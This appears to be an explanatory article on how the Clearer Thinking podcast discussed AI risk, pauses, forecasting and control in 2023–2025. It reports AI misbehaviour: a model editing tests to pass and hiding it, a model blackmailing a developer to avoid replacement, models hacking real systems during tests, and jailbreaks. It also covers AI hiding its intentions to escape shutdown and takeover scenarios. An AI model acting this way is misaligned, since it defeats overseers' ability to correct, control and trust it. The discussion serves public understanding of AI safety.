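# Spencer Greenberg's Clearer Thinking podcast on AI risk and forecasting, 2024 to 2025

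## The podcast and how it covered AI before 2024

Clearer Thinking with Spencer Greenberg is a weekly interview podcast about psychology, philosophy, science, society and technology. Greenberg, a mathematician and entrepreneur, also founded the organisation of the same name (Muir, *Thought-provoking episodes from 6 months of our podcast*, 2021). Its feed opens with ten episodes dated 13 October 2020 (Greenberg, *Clearer Thinking with Spencer Greenberg*). Greenberg marked the 200th episode in March 2024 with *Some of the best ideas from our 200 Clearer Thinking Podcast episodes*. The show was still covering AI in February 2026, when it discussed voice cloning (Clearer Thinking, 2026).

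Clearer Thinking says each guest brings four ideas to discuss, though several of the AI conversations stay on one subject. Greenberg usually restates the guest's argument, asks whether he has understood it, and then raises the objection he thinks a doubtful listener would make. He sometimes says he is speaking for the sceptics. His objections therefore don't reliably show what he believes, and on AI he often shares the concern he is questioning.

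A few terms recur in these conversations. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual tasks about as well as people, and superintelligence is AI that far outperforms people at nearly all of them. Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intend, and control is people's ability to direct, correct or shut it down, whatever its goals. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. AI timelines are forecasts of when AI will reach a stated level of ability. A pause is a halt to developing the largest AI models until developers meet stated safety conditions. A prediction market is a market whose prices serve as estimates of how likely events are.

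### The AI episodes of 2024 and 2025

At least ten Clearer Thinking episodes in 2024 and 2025 dealt mainly with where AI is heading. In the first, *Should we pause AI development* (2024), Joep Meindertsma argued for a pause. Kat Woods then discussed ways to slow AI down in *Concrete actions anyone can take to help improve AI safety* (2024), and Adam Russell looked for a position between doom and confidence in *AI apocalypticism vs. AI optimism* (2024). In 2025, Anthony Aguirre discussed the tension between autonomy and control in *AI* (2025), and Nate Soares discussed extinction in *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025).

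| No. | Date | Guest | Main question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 207 | 25 April 2024 | Joep Meindertsma | Should AI development stop until developers can do it safely? |
| 217 | 4 July 2024 | Kat Woods | Why slow AI down, and what can ordinary people do about it? |
| 221 | 2 August 2024 | Adam Russell | Is there a middle ground between apocalypticism and optimism? |
| 224 | August 2024 | Nick Bostrom | What is the path to utopia? |
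| 239 | December 2024 | Dwarkesh Patel | How fast is AI progressing? |
| 271 | July 2025 | Gabriel Alfour | Can institutions cope with powerful AI? |
| 273 | 31 July 2025 | Anthony Aguirre | Can an AI system be both autonomous and controllable? |
| 277 | August 2025 | Holden Karnofsky | How might advanced AI turn out well? |
| 279 | September 2025 | Kristian Rönn | How does competition push people towards harmful outcomes? |
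| 284 | 16 October 2025 | Nate Soares | Will superintelligence kill everyone? |

Dates without a day rest on the podcast feed or on the weekly numbering of the episodes.

AI came up in smaller ways in other episodes. In *Bonus episode for supporters!* (August 2024), Greenberg and a colleague discussed categories of AI risk, along with fitness for public office, political polarisation and the legacy of the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. Greenberg also lists an episode from that month with Anders Sandberg on physical limits and the long-term future. In *What listeners think Spencer's wrong about* (2025), episode 270, Greenberg went through criticisms of his views and work, and one topic was whether AI companies should have to watermark the text their systems produce. The economist Alex Imas discussed markets on the show in November 2025, and the questions Greenberg lists for him include whether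 AI will clarify people's thinking or make them easier to manipulate.

No episode with a critic of the AI risk arguments was found. None of the ten guests in the table is known for opposing those arguments, and no guest came on to oppose them in the episodes listed in the feed from July to November 2024 or from late November 2025 to January 2026. The podcast did air a full-length case for moving faster on AI in 2023.

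### Whether people could control a superintelligence

Greenberg's first guest on AI in 2021 was Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, who argued in Clearer Thinking's *Superintelligence and Consciousness* (2021) that people could not control a superintelligence at all. Greenberg also lists episodes that year with Robert Miles on AI safety in May, the philosopher Toby Ord on existential risk in July, and the language model GPT-3 in September, with the machine learning researcher Jeremy Nixon explaining the model.

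Yampolskiy began his research expecting that AI could be controlled, but changed his mind because every component of a solution he examined looked either provably impossible or very unlikely to work in practice. He argues that people are "either unsafe or not in control" however much a system decides for itself. A system that follows direct orders may carry them out in a way nobody wanted. If ordered to cure cancer, for example, it could eliminate the disease by killing everyone. A system that acts as an ideal adviser, knowing what is good for people and doing it unasked, might make them happy, but they would have given up the decisions and might never get them back. A system between these extremes consults people before it acts, but it can lead them to the answer it prefers because it knows more than they do and chooses which facts they see.

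Greenberg objected that such a clever system should work out what an order meant, just as someone who asks a friend for a drink doesn't need to rule out poison. Yampolskiy answered that the friend still has to guess between a Coke and a vodka. This was a weak reply, and Greenberg countered that Google's search engine guesses too, and people are satisfied when it guesses well. The danger must then depend on how much the system can do in the world when it guesses wrong, and a system that only supplied information might be less frightening. Yampolskiy had a stronger answer to this point. He said that information is easily turned into money and action, and that anyone who talks to an isolated system gives it a chance to manipulate them.

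Two years later, in Clearer Thinking's *Will AI destroy civilization in the near future?* (2023), Greenberg put the same question to Connor Leahy, head of the alignment company Conjecture, and got a better answer. Leahy distinguished understanding what people want from caring about it. He said ChatGPT can explain fairly well what its makers want from it, yet a jailbreak (a prompt written to get around a model's safeguards) makes it behave quite differently. Greater intelligence would improve the explanation without making the system act on it.

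Greenberg also asked Yampolskiy about several proposed remedies. One was debate, a method then under study at OpenAI, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides and a human judges. Yampolskiy compared this to lawyers working on a jury, where the winning side may be the one that best exploits the jurors' psychology. Greenberg shared this fear and doubted that the system arguing for the truth would have any advantage. Another remedy was training a system on people's ratings of its output. Yampolskiy replied that recommendation algorithms already predict what people will click on, and lead them into worse and worse material. He argued that a system that served what people would want if they were wiser would be serving somebody else. He described the whole field as a fractal, in which each paper solves one problem and reveals ten new ones inside the solution.

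This record is discouraging, but it isn't a proof. Some of the impossibility results Yampolskiy mentioned concern voting and ethics, where no procedure gives everyone what they want. A machine could leave many people partly dissatisfied and still be safe to live with. Success in control would also make the risk of misuse worse. Greenberg pointed out that whoever commanded an obedient superintelligence could use it against everyone else. Yampolskiy agreed, and called deliberate misuse the hardest problem of all.

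### Reid Hoffman and Connor Leahy on speed

By the middle of 2023, the podcast's discussion of AI had moved from hypothetical machines to products. On 1 June, in Clearer Thinking's *Large language models, deep peace, and the meaning crisis* (2023), Jim Rutt discussed what language models are doing when they produce text and the consequences of releasing them openly. Reid Hoffman and Leahy appeared a week apart later that month and drew opposite conclusions about the technology.

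Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn and of the AI company Inflection, gave three reasons for speeding up AI development in Clearer Thinking's *Is AI development moving too fast or not fast enough?* (2023). First, he said that billions of people lack a doctor or a decent school, and that every month of delay is a month they go without an AI medical assistant or tutor on their phones. Second, he said that larger models had so far proved easier to align than smaller ones, though he considered this somewhat stronger than a hypothesis and somewhat weaker than a proof. Third, he argued that the leading companies cared about safety, so a pause would hold back careful developers while careless ones continued.

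Greenberg's best objection was to the second reason. He said that bigger models may be easier to align, but that alignment failures also do more harm as models become more capable. At the time, people were getting ChatGPT to recite a napalm recipe by asking it to play a late grandmother telling bedtime stories. The recipe was already online, so this did little harm. A more capable model might help the user find the ingredients and fix mistakes, and one connected to the user's accounts might order everything and hide the purpose. Hoffman called this a great point and said that bad actors were his main worry. The objection weakens his case more than he acknowledged, because evidence that alignment gets easier doesn't show whether it does so faster than the potential harm grows.

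Hoffman proposed keeping the strongest models behind a monitored service and opposed releasing them openly, because nobody knew how to stop users from training the safeguards away. Greenberg doubted this would work, since he expected open models to follow six months or a year later and thought nobody could prevent it. Hoffman fully agreed, and suggested defending people by having larger models screen their email and messages for fraud written by smaller ones. Greenberg replied that attackers would move to channels without screening.

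They also disagreed about how much danger is acceptable. Greenberg supposed a 10% chance that building something smarter than humanity would end in ruin, and said nobody would board a plane with those odds. Hoffman replied that somebody will accept the odds, so the most cautious people should build it first. Greenberg answered that, to the people most worried about AI, a company shows too little concern just by building it. In a question-and-answer session at the end of the episode, Greenberg said that AI risk was not his own focus, but he complained that researchers each pursued their own strategy for making AI safe and rarely had to answer people who thought it would fail.

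Leahy argued that governments should stop company leaders who believe their work has that same 10 or 20% chance of killing everyone, just as the police stop drunk drivers. He expected the danger to come within years, from agents, meaning AI systems that act towards a goal on their own. His example was AutoGPT, a program that ran OpenAI's GPT-4 in a loop. The program prompts the model for a plan, carries out the first step (a web search, say), feeds the result back to the model, saves what seems useful and prompts it for the next step. In the early version Leahy tried, the sample goal provided was to make as much money as possible.

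The underlying argument predates AutoGPT. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and without interruption, so a capable system has reason to acquire resources and prevent interruptions. For example, a robot sent to fetch coffee will stop its owner from reaching the off switch, because it can't fetch the coffee once it is off. Leahy thought recent events had made this argument unnecessary, because companies were connecting their models to everything they could and hobbyists were running open models at home, so there would be no single off switch.

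Greenberg kept returning to the gap between AI agents doing harm and AI killing everyone. A money-making system might blackmail people or hack a stock exchange without ending the world. Leahy disliked giving scenarios because critics attack one detail and dismiss the rest. He instead asked Greenberg to imagine a thousand tireless copies of the mathematician John von Neumann, all without conscience. Greenberg improved the argument by breaking it into steps. He asked whether the thousand could make a billion dollars, whether they could use it to make a hundred thousand more copies, and whether those could build an army of drones. Each step seemed plausible to him, but the probability of all of them happening could still be small, and neither man estimated how likely any step was.

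Greenberg also objected that people do not behave like this, since no paperclip factory owner would end life on Earth to make more paperclips. Leahy answered that most people try for a while and then settle for a good enough result. He said AI systems are more like the hobbyists who spend years trying to finish a video game a few seconds faster, because developers train the systems to get the highest score they can. Greenberg instead suggested that people have many drives, such as love of their children and a wish to save effort, which limit one another. Leahy accepted this but said that nobody knew how to build such drives into a machine. This is his strongest argument, because it depends on a gap in knowledge rather than on a particular account of how the world ends.

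Conjecture's own research had a more modest goal than alignment. Leahy wanted systems that solve problems only in the ways people do and record their reasoning so a person can check it step by step. Greenberg pointed out that scientists often work from hunches they cannot explain. Leahy agreed, but argued that most science happens in the open, between people, on paper and in institutions, and that this part could be reproduced. He said even a working version would obey harmful orders, and that if told to shoot its user in the foot, it would take off the whole leg. He expected the next couple of years to bring agents that killed everyone, a slowdown, or partly safe systems of this kind.

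### Forecasts, and futures nobody has pictured

Leahy's dates rested on his sense that progress would continue as it had. Other guests had more careful methods. Peter Wildeford, co-head of the research group Rethink Priorities, argued in Clearer Thinking's *Forecasting the things that matter* (2022) that people should decide whom to trust by track record and much less by prestige. He would rather believe someone without a degree whose last five predictions came true than a Harvard graduate whose last five failed.

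Prediction markets are one way to collect such judgements. A trader buys a contract that pays one dollar if an event happens and nothing if it does not, so a price of 20 cents implies a 20% chance. People who judge badly lose money and leave. Metaculus, a forecasting website on which Wildeford then ranked 40th, uses points instead of money, and one of its two combined forecasts gives more weight to people who have been right before. Points discourage bad guesses less than money does. Wildeford recalled a question about Elon Musk that drew thousands of newcomers, who distorted the result with poor guesses and lost no money by doing so.

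Greenberg saw that prediction markets would struggle with the questions that matter for AI. A bet on the state of the technology in ten years locks up the stake for ten years. If money earns 5% a year elsewhere, a contract certain to pay a dollar in a decade is worth about 61 cents today, so its price would no longer match the probability. Wildeford agreed that markets were useful for only a year or two ahead. Metaculus avoids the problem because nobody has to put up money. Greenberg also noted that some things are far harder to forecast than others, which makes forecasters' records difficult to compare. This is a serious weakness for AI timelines, because a forecaster may have an excellent record on elections but none on AGI, where the questions have yet to resolve.

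Danny Hernandez, an early researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, worked from measurements. In Clearer Thinking's *How quickly is AI advancing?* (2023) he described three trends behind AI progress. Chips give more computation per dollar, developers spend more dollars, and better algorithms get the same result from less computation. By his estimates, between 2012 and 2018 spending raised the computation behind the largest models about 40,000 times, cheaper hardware added a factor of 8 and better algorithms a factor of 44. The factors multiply:

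40,000 × 8 × 44 ≈ 14 million

He had measured the algorithmic part himself by tracking how much computation it took to match AlexNet, the image-recognition system that set off the deep learning boom in 2012, and found that the amount halved every 16 months. He expected hardware and algorithms to keep improving at the same pace for perhaps ten or twenty years. He was less sure about spending, because its growth had already slowed from about eightfold a year to between twofold and fourfold. The largest models already cost $20 million to $100 million to train, and even at the slower rate that would soon reach billions.

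From this he concluded that there was at least a 10% chance that within about ten years AI could do his job, and the job of everyone at his company, as well as they could. He was being deliberately cautious, and thought even this minimum was high enough to justify a great deal of attention.

Greenberg asked whether more computation would keep producing abilities people care about, and whether developers would run out of text to train on. Hernandez saw no sign of diminishing returns. He thought a data shortage was possible but not the most likely obstacle, and he was reluctant to say more because a solution would be so valuable. He also acknowledged that although progress averaged over many tests follows a straight line, individual abilities arrive unpredictably. The trends can therefore suggest how much more impressive models will become, but not when one will gain a particular dangerous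 ability.

Radiology was the most awkward case for Hernandez. Greenberg said that people had predicted its automation for years and that it did not seem to have happened. Hernandez blamed regulation, legal liability and inertia, and thought that a health system built from scratch would employ far fewer radiologists. If he is right, AI's effects may come years later than a forecast of its abilities would suggest.

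Darren McKee, author of the book *Uncontrollable*, was less interested in dates. He argued in Clearer Thinking's *We can't mitigate AI risks we've never imagined* (2023) that many people dismiss AI risk because they take their inability to picture it as evidence that it isn't real. As an example, he cited *The Economist*'s guide to 2020, which professional analysts wrote in late 2019 and which did not mention a pandemic. He recommended using foresight alongside forecasting. Forecasting means estimating the probability of a specific event by a specific date, while foresight means supposing that AGI has arrived in ten, twenty or thirty years and asking in each case what must have happened first.

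Greenberg raised two problems with imagining future scenarios. A vivid scenario is almost certainly wrong in its details, and critics can fairly say so, but an abstract warning leaves people with nothing to imagine. The exercise also produces any number of futures without showing which are likely. McKee mostly agreed. He said that foresight yields no obvious policy and that its chief use is to expose assumptions people did not know they held. He answered the problem of detail with a comparison to chess, where anyone who plays the best program knows they will lose but not how. He was firmer about people who decline to take a view, arguing that doing nothing in practice sides with those who think nothing needs doing. Greenberg replied that nobody can attend to every problem, so leaving most of them alone is often reasonable.

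McKee separated alignment from control more plainly than earlier guests had. Alignment means an AI system does what people want in the way they want, and control means they can stop it when it does not. Solving either problem would make the other much less urgent. Greenberg thought this distinction left out the danger he had raised with Yampolskiy in 2021, that an AI system might fully obey a company or person who wanted power over everyone else.

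## The case for halting advanced AI

Three guests after 2023 argued for stopping or slowing the development of more capable AI. Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch software entrepreneur, founded the campaign group PauseAI in 2023. Kat Woods, who runs the AI safety charity Nonlinear, would welcome almost any regulation that slowed AI development. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), wants a worldwide ban on developing superintelligence. Meindertsma's case requires only a small chance of disaster, whereas Soares has to defend the much stronger claim that disaster is close to certain.

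### A pause until AI is provably safe

In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, called for a six-month pause in training the largest models. Speaking on Clearer Thinking in April 2024, Meindertsma called for a pause with no fixed end. Under his proposal, existing models would stay legal and developers could still build smaller ones, but nobody could train a larger one until its makers could guarantee mathematically that it wouldn't behave in very dangerous ways. He had in mind a system that pursues its own objective and can't be shut down, or one that helps someone make a biological weapon or a cyberweapon.

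Meindertsma's main example was the zero-day, a software flaw that the program's developers don't know about, so no repair exists when an attacker first uses it. Finding one is slow work, and he put the price at about $100,000. He said Stuxnet, the virus that attacked Iranian nuclear facilities, used seven zero-days, though published analyses usually count four. He argued that if an AI system could find such flaws for a few cents each, attackers and defenders would both have them. Defenders need a couple of weeks on average to repair their systems, and attackers can strike in the meantime. A few malicious users could therefore do great damage even if nearly everyone else used the tool for repairs.

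Part of this had come true by late 2026. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) describes organisations rushing to patch flaws that AI had helped find, including some in PHP, a language that runs websites around the world. Jay Clayton, the US director of national intelligence, blamed the patching for an outage at the National Security Agency. Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the Federal Aviation Administration had failures within the same few days, but neither the government nor the companies found evidence of an attack, and Microsoft said AI had not caused its outage. The outages are therefore poor evidence that AI hacking is out of control. A Google report from the same week comes closer to what Meindertsma feared. Google found attackers using AI to work backwards from a security patch to the flaw it repairs, which leaves anyone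 slow to install the patch exposed.

Greenberg couldn't see how a guarantee of safety would help here. A system that can find flaws in its user's code can find them in anyone's, and it can't determine who owns the code. Meindertsma agreed, saying he had no idea how to build a provably safe system, didn't know exactly how to define one and wasn't convinced that anyone could build one. He was more confident that current models are provably unsafe, because users have jailbroken virtually every large language model released. The jailbreaks show that developers can't enforce their own rules, but not how much harm results when users break them.

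Greenberg said that even a flashlight isn't provably safe, since someone could kill with it, so the standard has to concern how severe the danger is. Meindertsma accepted this and suggested that a safe system should at least be unable to escape human control. He left the rest to mathematicians and safety researchers. He also wanted agreement on who would own and control such a system before work resumed.

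Greenberg then took the part of a company founder who is told to stop but not when he may start again. Meindertsma admitted that the proposal was vague, but said that a pause, unlike superhuman intelligence, is reversible. This is a good reason to accept some delay, but it conflicts with his earlier admission, because a pause that ends only when developers meet an impossible condition is a permanent ban. He would then have to justify losing the benefits for good, including the medical ones Reid Hoffman had described in 2023. The lower standard of human control would avoid this problem, but it would mean giving up the demand for proof.

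Another objection was that AI was still too limited to be dangerous. Meindertsma agreed that a pause could come too early, but argued that nobody can tell what a model will be able to do before training it. He put the chance that the next training run would produce a dangerous system above 1% and thought that was enough to stop, though he didn't explain how he reached the figure. He wanted a pause to give safety researchers more time, because their work was falling behind.

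Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, disputes that the time would have been useful. Dario Amodei heads Anthropic, one of the companies building the largest models, and now wants development to slow down. But he thinks slowing down made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak to act coherently or deceive anyone, and studying their alignment was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This is a serious objection to the timing of Meindertsma's pause, but models capable enough for useful alignment research are also nearly dangerous enough to need the pause. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents could be capable of taking over the internet.

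### How capable is too capable

Greenberg also asked why AI should be treated differently from electricity or the internet, which nobody paused and which led to thousands of other inventions. Meindertsma answered that people build new things on top of electricity, whereas AI could discover whole new branches of knowledge by itself. Greenberg made the difference clearer by imagining a company that could switch on a million Alan Turings, each working at 1,000 times the speed of a human mind and knowing most of what is on the internet. Together they would do a billion years of Turing's work every year. The comparison with earlier technologies fails if AI gets that far, because people made the inventions that followed from electricity.

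Sceptics doubt that AI will reach superintelligence, or that the term means anything. Greenberg presented their argument that GPT-4 already knew more than any person but was still less capable than most people in some ways. On this view, intelligence is a bundle of separate abilities, and superintelligence is a misleading idea. Meindertsma replied that an AI could be dangerous without being better than people at everything. He said some combinations of abilities must be dangerous, though he couldn't say which. Since nobody can predict the combination in advance, he would still base the legal limit on the size of the model.

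In July 2024, Woods told Clearer Thinking that she worried about what she called the "minimum viable x-risk", the least capable AI that could kill everyone. She said it might be no smarter than Einstein if a dictator could run a billion copies that worked together. Greenberg asked whether she meant a system that could kill everyone or one that was likely to. She said she meant both, and compared the first kind to nuclear weapons, which have not wiped people out but which she wishes nobody had developed.

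Greenberg was less satisfied with Woods's accounts of how it might happen. She suggested that an AI system might poison every water supply, and he said such scenarios sounded like magic, because nobody knows what abilities a system would need to do that. She chose nuclear war as an easier route, and Greenberg filled in the steps himself. A later model with access to email could impersonate officials and persuade people that an attack was coming, or it could break into a badly protected arsenal, since it would know operating manuals that no human hacker bothers to read. These steps are easier to believe than the poisoned water, but they end in nuclear war, and Woods said little about how the system would then deal with the survivors.

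Meindertsma described the accelerationists, an online movement that wants the opposite of a pause. Its members mostly deny that AI poses catastrophic risks, and they argue that everyone should have their own superintelligence so that no one can dominate. He thought such a world would be unstable because one owner would use their system to seize territory or disable the others, and such attacks would continue until only one superintelligence was left. Greenberg agreed, except that he could imagine everyone safely having one if people knew how to constrain these systems extremely well. The accelerationists' plan therefore also depends on first solving the unsolved problem of control, which is why Meindertsma thought they should support a pause.

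### Why helpful behaviour settles so little

Soares argued on Clearer Thinking in October 2025 that an AI system would turn against people even though its makers train it to help them, because developers grow AI rather than craft it. They write the procedure that uses data to adjust an enormous network of numbers, but they do not choose what the network becomes. If it misbehaves, they cannot find and delete a line of code that causes the problem. They train it some more, which in his view replaces one set of strange drives with another.

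Soares compared this with evolution, as Woods had done. Natural selection favoured people who passed on their genes, and it gave them a taste for sweet and fatty food. Among early humans that taste led to a healthy diet, so an observer would have seen no problem. Once people could make their own food they invented Oreos, and once they understood reproduction they invented birth control. They had only ever wanted things that used to go along with passing on their genes, not to pass on the genes themselves. Soares expects a system that seems helpful in training to diverge in the same way once it can create options that training never offered.

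Greenberg pointed out that developers work hard to prevent this. They fine-tune a model on examples of good answers, have people compare pairs of answers, train a second model to predict which answers people prefer, and add written instructions. He said twice that GPT-5 was clearly better controlled than GPT-3, and asked why that should not give people hope.

Soares replied with two theories of early humans, one that they care about reproducing and the other that they care about things that happen to lead to it. Both predict that cleverer humans will have more children while they live in the environment they evolved in, so watching them there can't show which theory is right. Similarly, a model that has learned to care about its users and a model with odd drives that overlap with helpfulness will both look better as training improves. Only cases where the theories predict different behavior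 can show which is right, and he thinks the failures are such cases.

Soares gave several examples. Chatbots keep inventing court cases in legal briefs even when users tell them to admit ignorance. He guessed that a drive to produce text like a lawyer's, left over from learning to predict words, overpowers the later training. Some chatbots have encouraged users who were losing touch with reality, though when asked directly they say such a person should get some sleep. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, he said, would edit the tests for a programming task to make them easier to pass, apologise when caught, and then do it again but hide it better. Greenberg suggested that the chatbots encouraging these users might just be obedient, since developers had rewarded the models for answers that users liked. Soares conceded that the line was blurry.

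The argument about the two theories is sound within its limits, but Soares applies it unevenly. If failures are evidence for strange drives, a steady fall in failures should be at least weak evidence against them. He accepts that developers may eventually hide the problem from most people, but says this wouldn't mean they had solved it. That may be true, but then a developer could show him almost nothing before superintelligence arrives that would change his mind. He compares the difficulty to appointing a dictator. Letting a man pretend to rule a village for a week reveals little about what he will do with a real army, and Soares thinks it is simply bad luck that AI poses the same difficulty.

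Later evidence has not settled the matter. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 481 million transcripts for signs that its models had reached the internet. The search found four incidents in which models had broken into real systems, all during security tests in which they had been told they were in a simulation. Serious failures of this kind were therefore very rare. But in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic attributed three of them to poor security and also to the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, adds that companies' alignment scores are hard to interpret, because training may only have taught the models to game the tests. The problem of the two theories therefore applies to the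 companies' own measurements too.

The harm that strange drives could do also depends on the models' abilities. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) begins its argument about misalignment by claiming that the company's models are unlikely to have "strong covert capabilities". It lists as one limitation that abilities and propensities might change suddenly with scale. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined this part of the report for METR, a group that evaluates AI models, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, did not test the models themselves, and called their review relatively lightweight.

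Limited ability becomes less of a protection as models improve. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published two weeks later, METR again found the catastrophic risk low, but thought the July models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automating AI research.

### From strange goals to extinction

Soares explains how odd drives would lead to extinction with the argument about resources that Connor Leahy had used in 2023. In this argument, a system that can do its own science and build its own factories would keep building until people had no room to live. It wouldn't hate them, any more than a builder hates the ants under a skyscraper. The argument doesn't require the system to improve itself suddenly, though Soares thinks that could happen.

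Greenberg objected that people often decide they have enough. Soares replied that they then turn to something else they want, as when someone works less to spend time with family. He added that most people seem unambitious only because they can't reshape the world, and that they would still have wishes if a genie offered to grant them. Developers could perhaps make a lazy AI, he said, but nobody would pay for it. This last point is about what companies will choose to build, so it supports regulation more than it supports the view that the danger is unavoidable.

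Soares thinks that a system caring about people a little would not save them. Humans liked some things about wolves and bred them into dogs, and a system that partly liked people might turn them into something it preferred. Woods fears near misses in giving a system the right goals even more than complete failures. A system that wanted people to click on advertisements would have a reason to keep them alive and might farm them for clicks as people farm pigs, and she would rather be an ant, which people mostly ignore, than a pig.

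Soares also doesn't expect people to switch the system off. He would like every data centre to have an off switch, but he thinks a clever system that expected to be shut down would hide its intentions until it had copied itself elsewhere. MIRI had looked for simple mathematical models of an AI that lets people correct its goals, but every proposal had holes. This is some evidence that the problem is hard, but it doesn't show that no solution exists.

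Greenberg relayed a complaint that climate scientists offer data and models while people worried about AI offer theory. Soares admitted that he had no meaningful statistics, but he thought the burden of proof should fall on those who say that building machines smarter than people will go fine. That is a fair demand to make of the companies. It supports caution, but it can't by itself support his near certainty that everyone would die.

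### Making a halt hold

If careful developers stop, careless ones may carry on and overtake them. Greenberg put this to all three guests. Meindertsma proposed controlling the hardware. The Dutch company ASML makes the machines that the Taiwanese company TSMC uses to manufacture nearly all advanced AI chips, and Nvidia designed most of those chips, so governments could track them through very few firms. Woods suggested capping the computation used to train a model and fitting chips with a remote off switch. Soares would let companies keep running current models, but would have data centres inspected to make sure nobody was training new ones. Such centres draw as much power as a small city, so they are hard to hide. He warned that this won't last, because a human runs on about 100 watts, which shows that intelligence needs far less power than AI now uses.

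Woods also argued from history. Countries have left human cloning alone, biological weapons have advanced slowly, and most countries that want nuclear weapons don't have them. She thinks AI would be easier to hold back, because North Korea could copy a bomb others had already invented, but nobody yet knows how to build the AI she fears. The examples are weaker than she suggests. Human cloning never had AI's profit potential, and the nuclear powers kept their own weapons while discouraging everyone else's. That strengthens her case for a halt before the invention, but such a halt has no close precedent.

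She expected a pause to spread once it started. After Britain abolished slavery, it pressed other countries to do the same, partly from conviction and partly because it didn't want rivals to keep an advantage it had given up. A country that stopped building AI would have the same reasons to press others. She added that American and Chinese leaders each say they can't slow down because the other won't, which she took to mean that they already agree. Greenberg doubted this, since wanting not to be overtaken is different from wanting to stop.

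The companies have since given her some support. In September 2026, White reported in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* that major developers had backed Amodei's proposal. The proposal falls well short of a halt because it would let training continue, with independent evaluators working inside the companies, common limits among firms in democracies, and agreements with authoritarian governments where possible.

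Soares would go much further. He thinks countries should try diplomacy first, but if one refused to stop building superintelligence, others should sabotage the project, with special forces if necessary. He cited American strikes on Iranian nuclear sites as a precedent. He also rejected a single international project, which Meindertsma had thought safer than a race, arguing that the first attempt at superintelligence has to work and first theories are always slightly wrong. Amodei (2026) takes almost the opposite view of the risk, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that its size depends heavily on how developers train and test their systems.

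Soares doubts that a ban could last forever, so he would use the time to make people more intelligent, in the hope that they could solve alignment.

Woods suggested that ordinary listeners give money to PauseAI or to alignment researchers, volunteer, and post about AI risk online. She and Soares recommended calling elected representatives. Meindertsma cited surveys in which about 70% of people wanted AI to slow down, but Greenberg thought politicians might discount them because voters' everyday worries are about health care and schools. Meindertsma agreed that this was probably true. Woods had heard from people in politics that constituents rarely call, so a three-minute conversation can count for more than a survey answer.

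## Controllable AI, competition and institutions

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who runs the Future of Life Institute, told Clearer Thinking in July 2025 that governments should stop companies from building superintelligence. He thinks humans couldn't control even a well-meaning superintelligence, so his case, unlike Soares's, doesn't rest on AI having strange drives. In his view, competition is pushing companies towards superintelligence anyway. Gabriel Alfour and Kristian Rönn, who appeared on the show that summer, also attributed much of the danger to weak institutions and bad incentives.

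### Why a safe system might be out of control

Aguirre distinguishes safety from control. Parents try hard to keep their children safe although the children don't control them, while a chief executive controls even employees who disagree with everything the company stands for. Aguirre expects a superintelligence to be like the parents at best.

For him, control also requires that people can follow what a system is doing and why. Following, correcting and stopping a system all take human attention, which the system has to wait for. Autonomy is the ability to carry on without waiting, so a more autonomous system needs less of the human input that control consists of.

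Greater intelligence makes the conflict worse because it comes with speed and complexity. Aguirre asked Greenberg to imagine a loyal employee who thinks and moves a thousand times faster than everyone else. If he is told to invent a fusion reactor, he might want to ask whether it should produce 10 gigawatts or 100. If his manager takes an hour to reply, the wait feels to him like six weeks, so he will probably decide for himself. Aguirre said nobody could keep up with fifty such workers running in parallel, and he compared the relationship to a fern controlling General Motors.

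Greenberg tested this on a hypothetical system that could almost exist already. Its owner connects a language model to his email and bank account, tells it to make money and goes to sleep. By morning it has taken 20,000 actions, too many for him to check whether he approves of them. Aguirre said the owner needs either a system that knows his preferences in great detail or the chance to watch, correct and stop it. A middle option would be to let the system work freely and require the owner's approval only for a few serious steps, such as moving money. That would slow the system somewhat, which suggests that the obstacle to control is partly commercial.

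Greenberg also asked whether stronger models might be easier to control, as Reid Hoffman had argued in 2023. Aguirre answered, as Leahy had, that understanding people isn't the same as caring about them. He cited an Anthropic test in which a model that learned of its planned replacement tried to blackmail a developer, something earlier models weren't capable enough to come up with. The test is evidence that models can now do this, but it gives little indication of how often they would. Aguirre also saw some signs that models' ethics become more coherent as the models improve.

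That coherence is his main hope for a superintelligence nobody controls. People once ate insects and have come to care about their welfare, so perhaps other minds will also come to value living things. He doesn't think developers can ensure this by giving a system good values at the start. If systems run a hundred times faster than people, they could go through a century of cultural change in a year, and nobody can predict where that would lead. Greenberg described two Anthropic models that talked to each other at length and ended up exchanging spiral symbols and declarations of gratitude.

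Greenberg then raised the danger of one person commanding an obedient superintelligence, as he had with Roman Yampolskiy in 2021. Aguirre worried less about this because he guessed that any AI strong enough to overpower the world would also escape its owner's control.

### Limits on computation

Aguirre reads AGI as "autonomous general intelligence", a combination of high intelligence, generality and autonomy. Many useful systems lack at least one of these. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is highly intelligent but narrow, and a self-driving car is autonomous but narrow. He wants developers to start with a problem and build only what it requires, since a calendar assistant doesn't need expertise in virology. Companies can make more money from systems that do everything, so he wants the law to counter that incentive.

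Keep the Future Human's *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of the essay he published in March 2025, gives the details. It proposes a cap of 10²⁷ FLOP (single arithmetic operations) on the total computation behind any model's output, and a speed limit of 10²⁰ FLOP per second on running one. A cluster working at the speed limit would reach the total in about four months:

10²⁷ ÷ 10²⁰ = 10⁷ seconds ≈ 116 days

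Developers would have to report any model above 10²⁵ FLOP or 10¹⁸ FLOP per second. Below the caps, the rules depend on how many of the three properties a system has. Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes* set out five tiers. They use the term "safety case" for a developer's documented argument that a system is safe enough.

| System | Before training | Before release |
|---|---|---|
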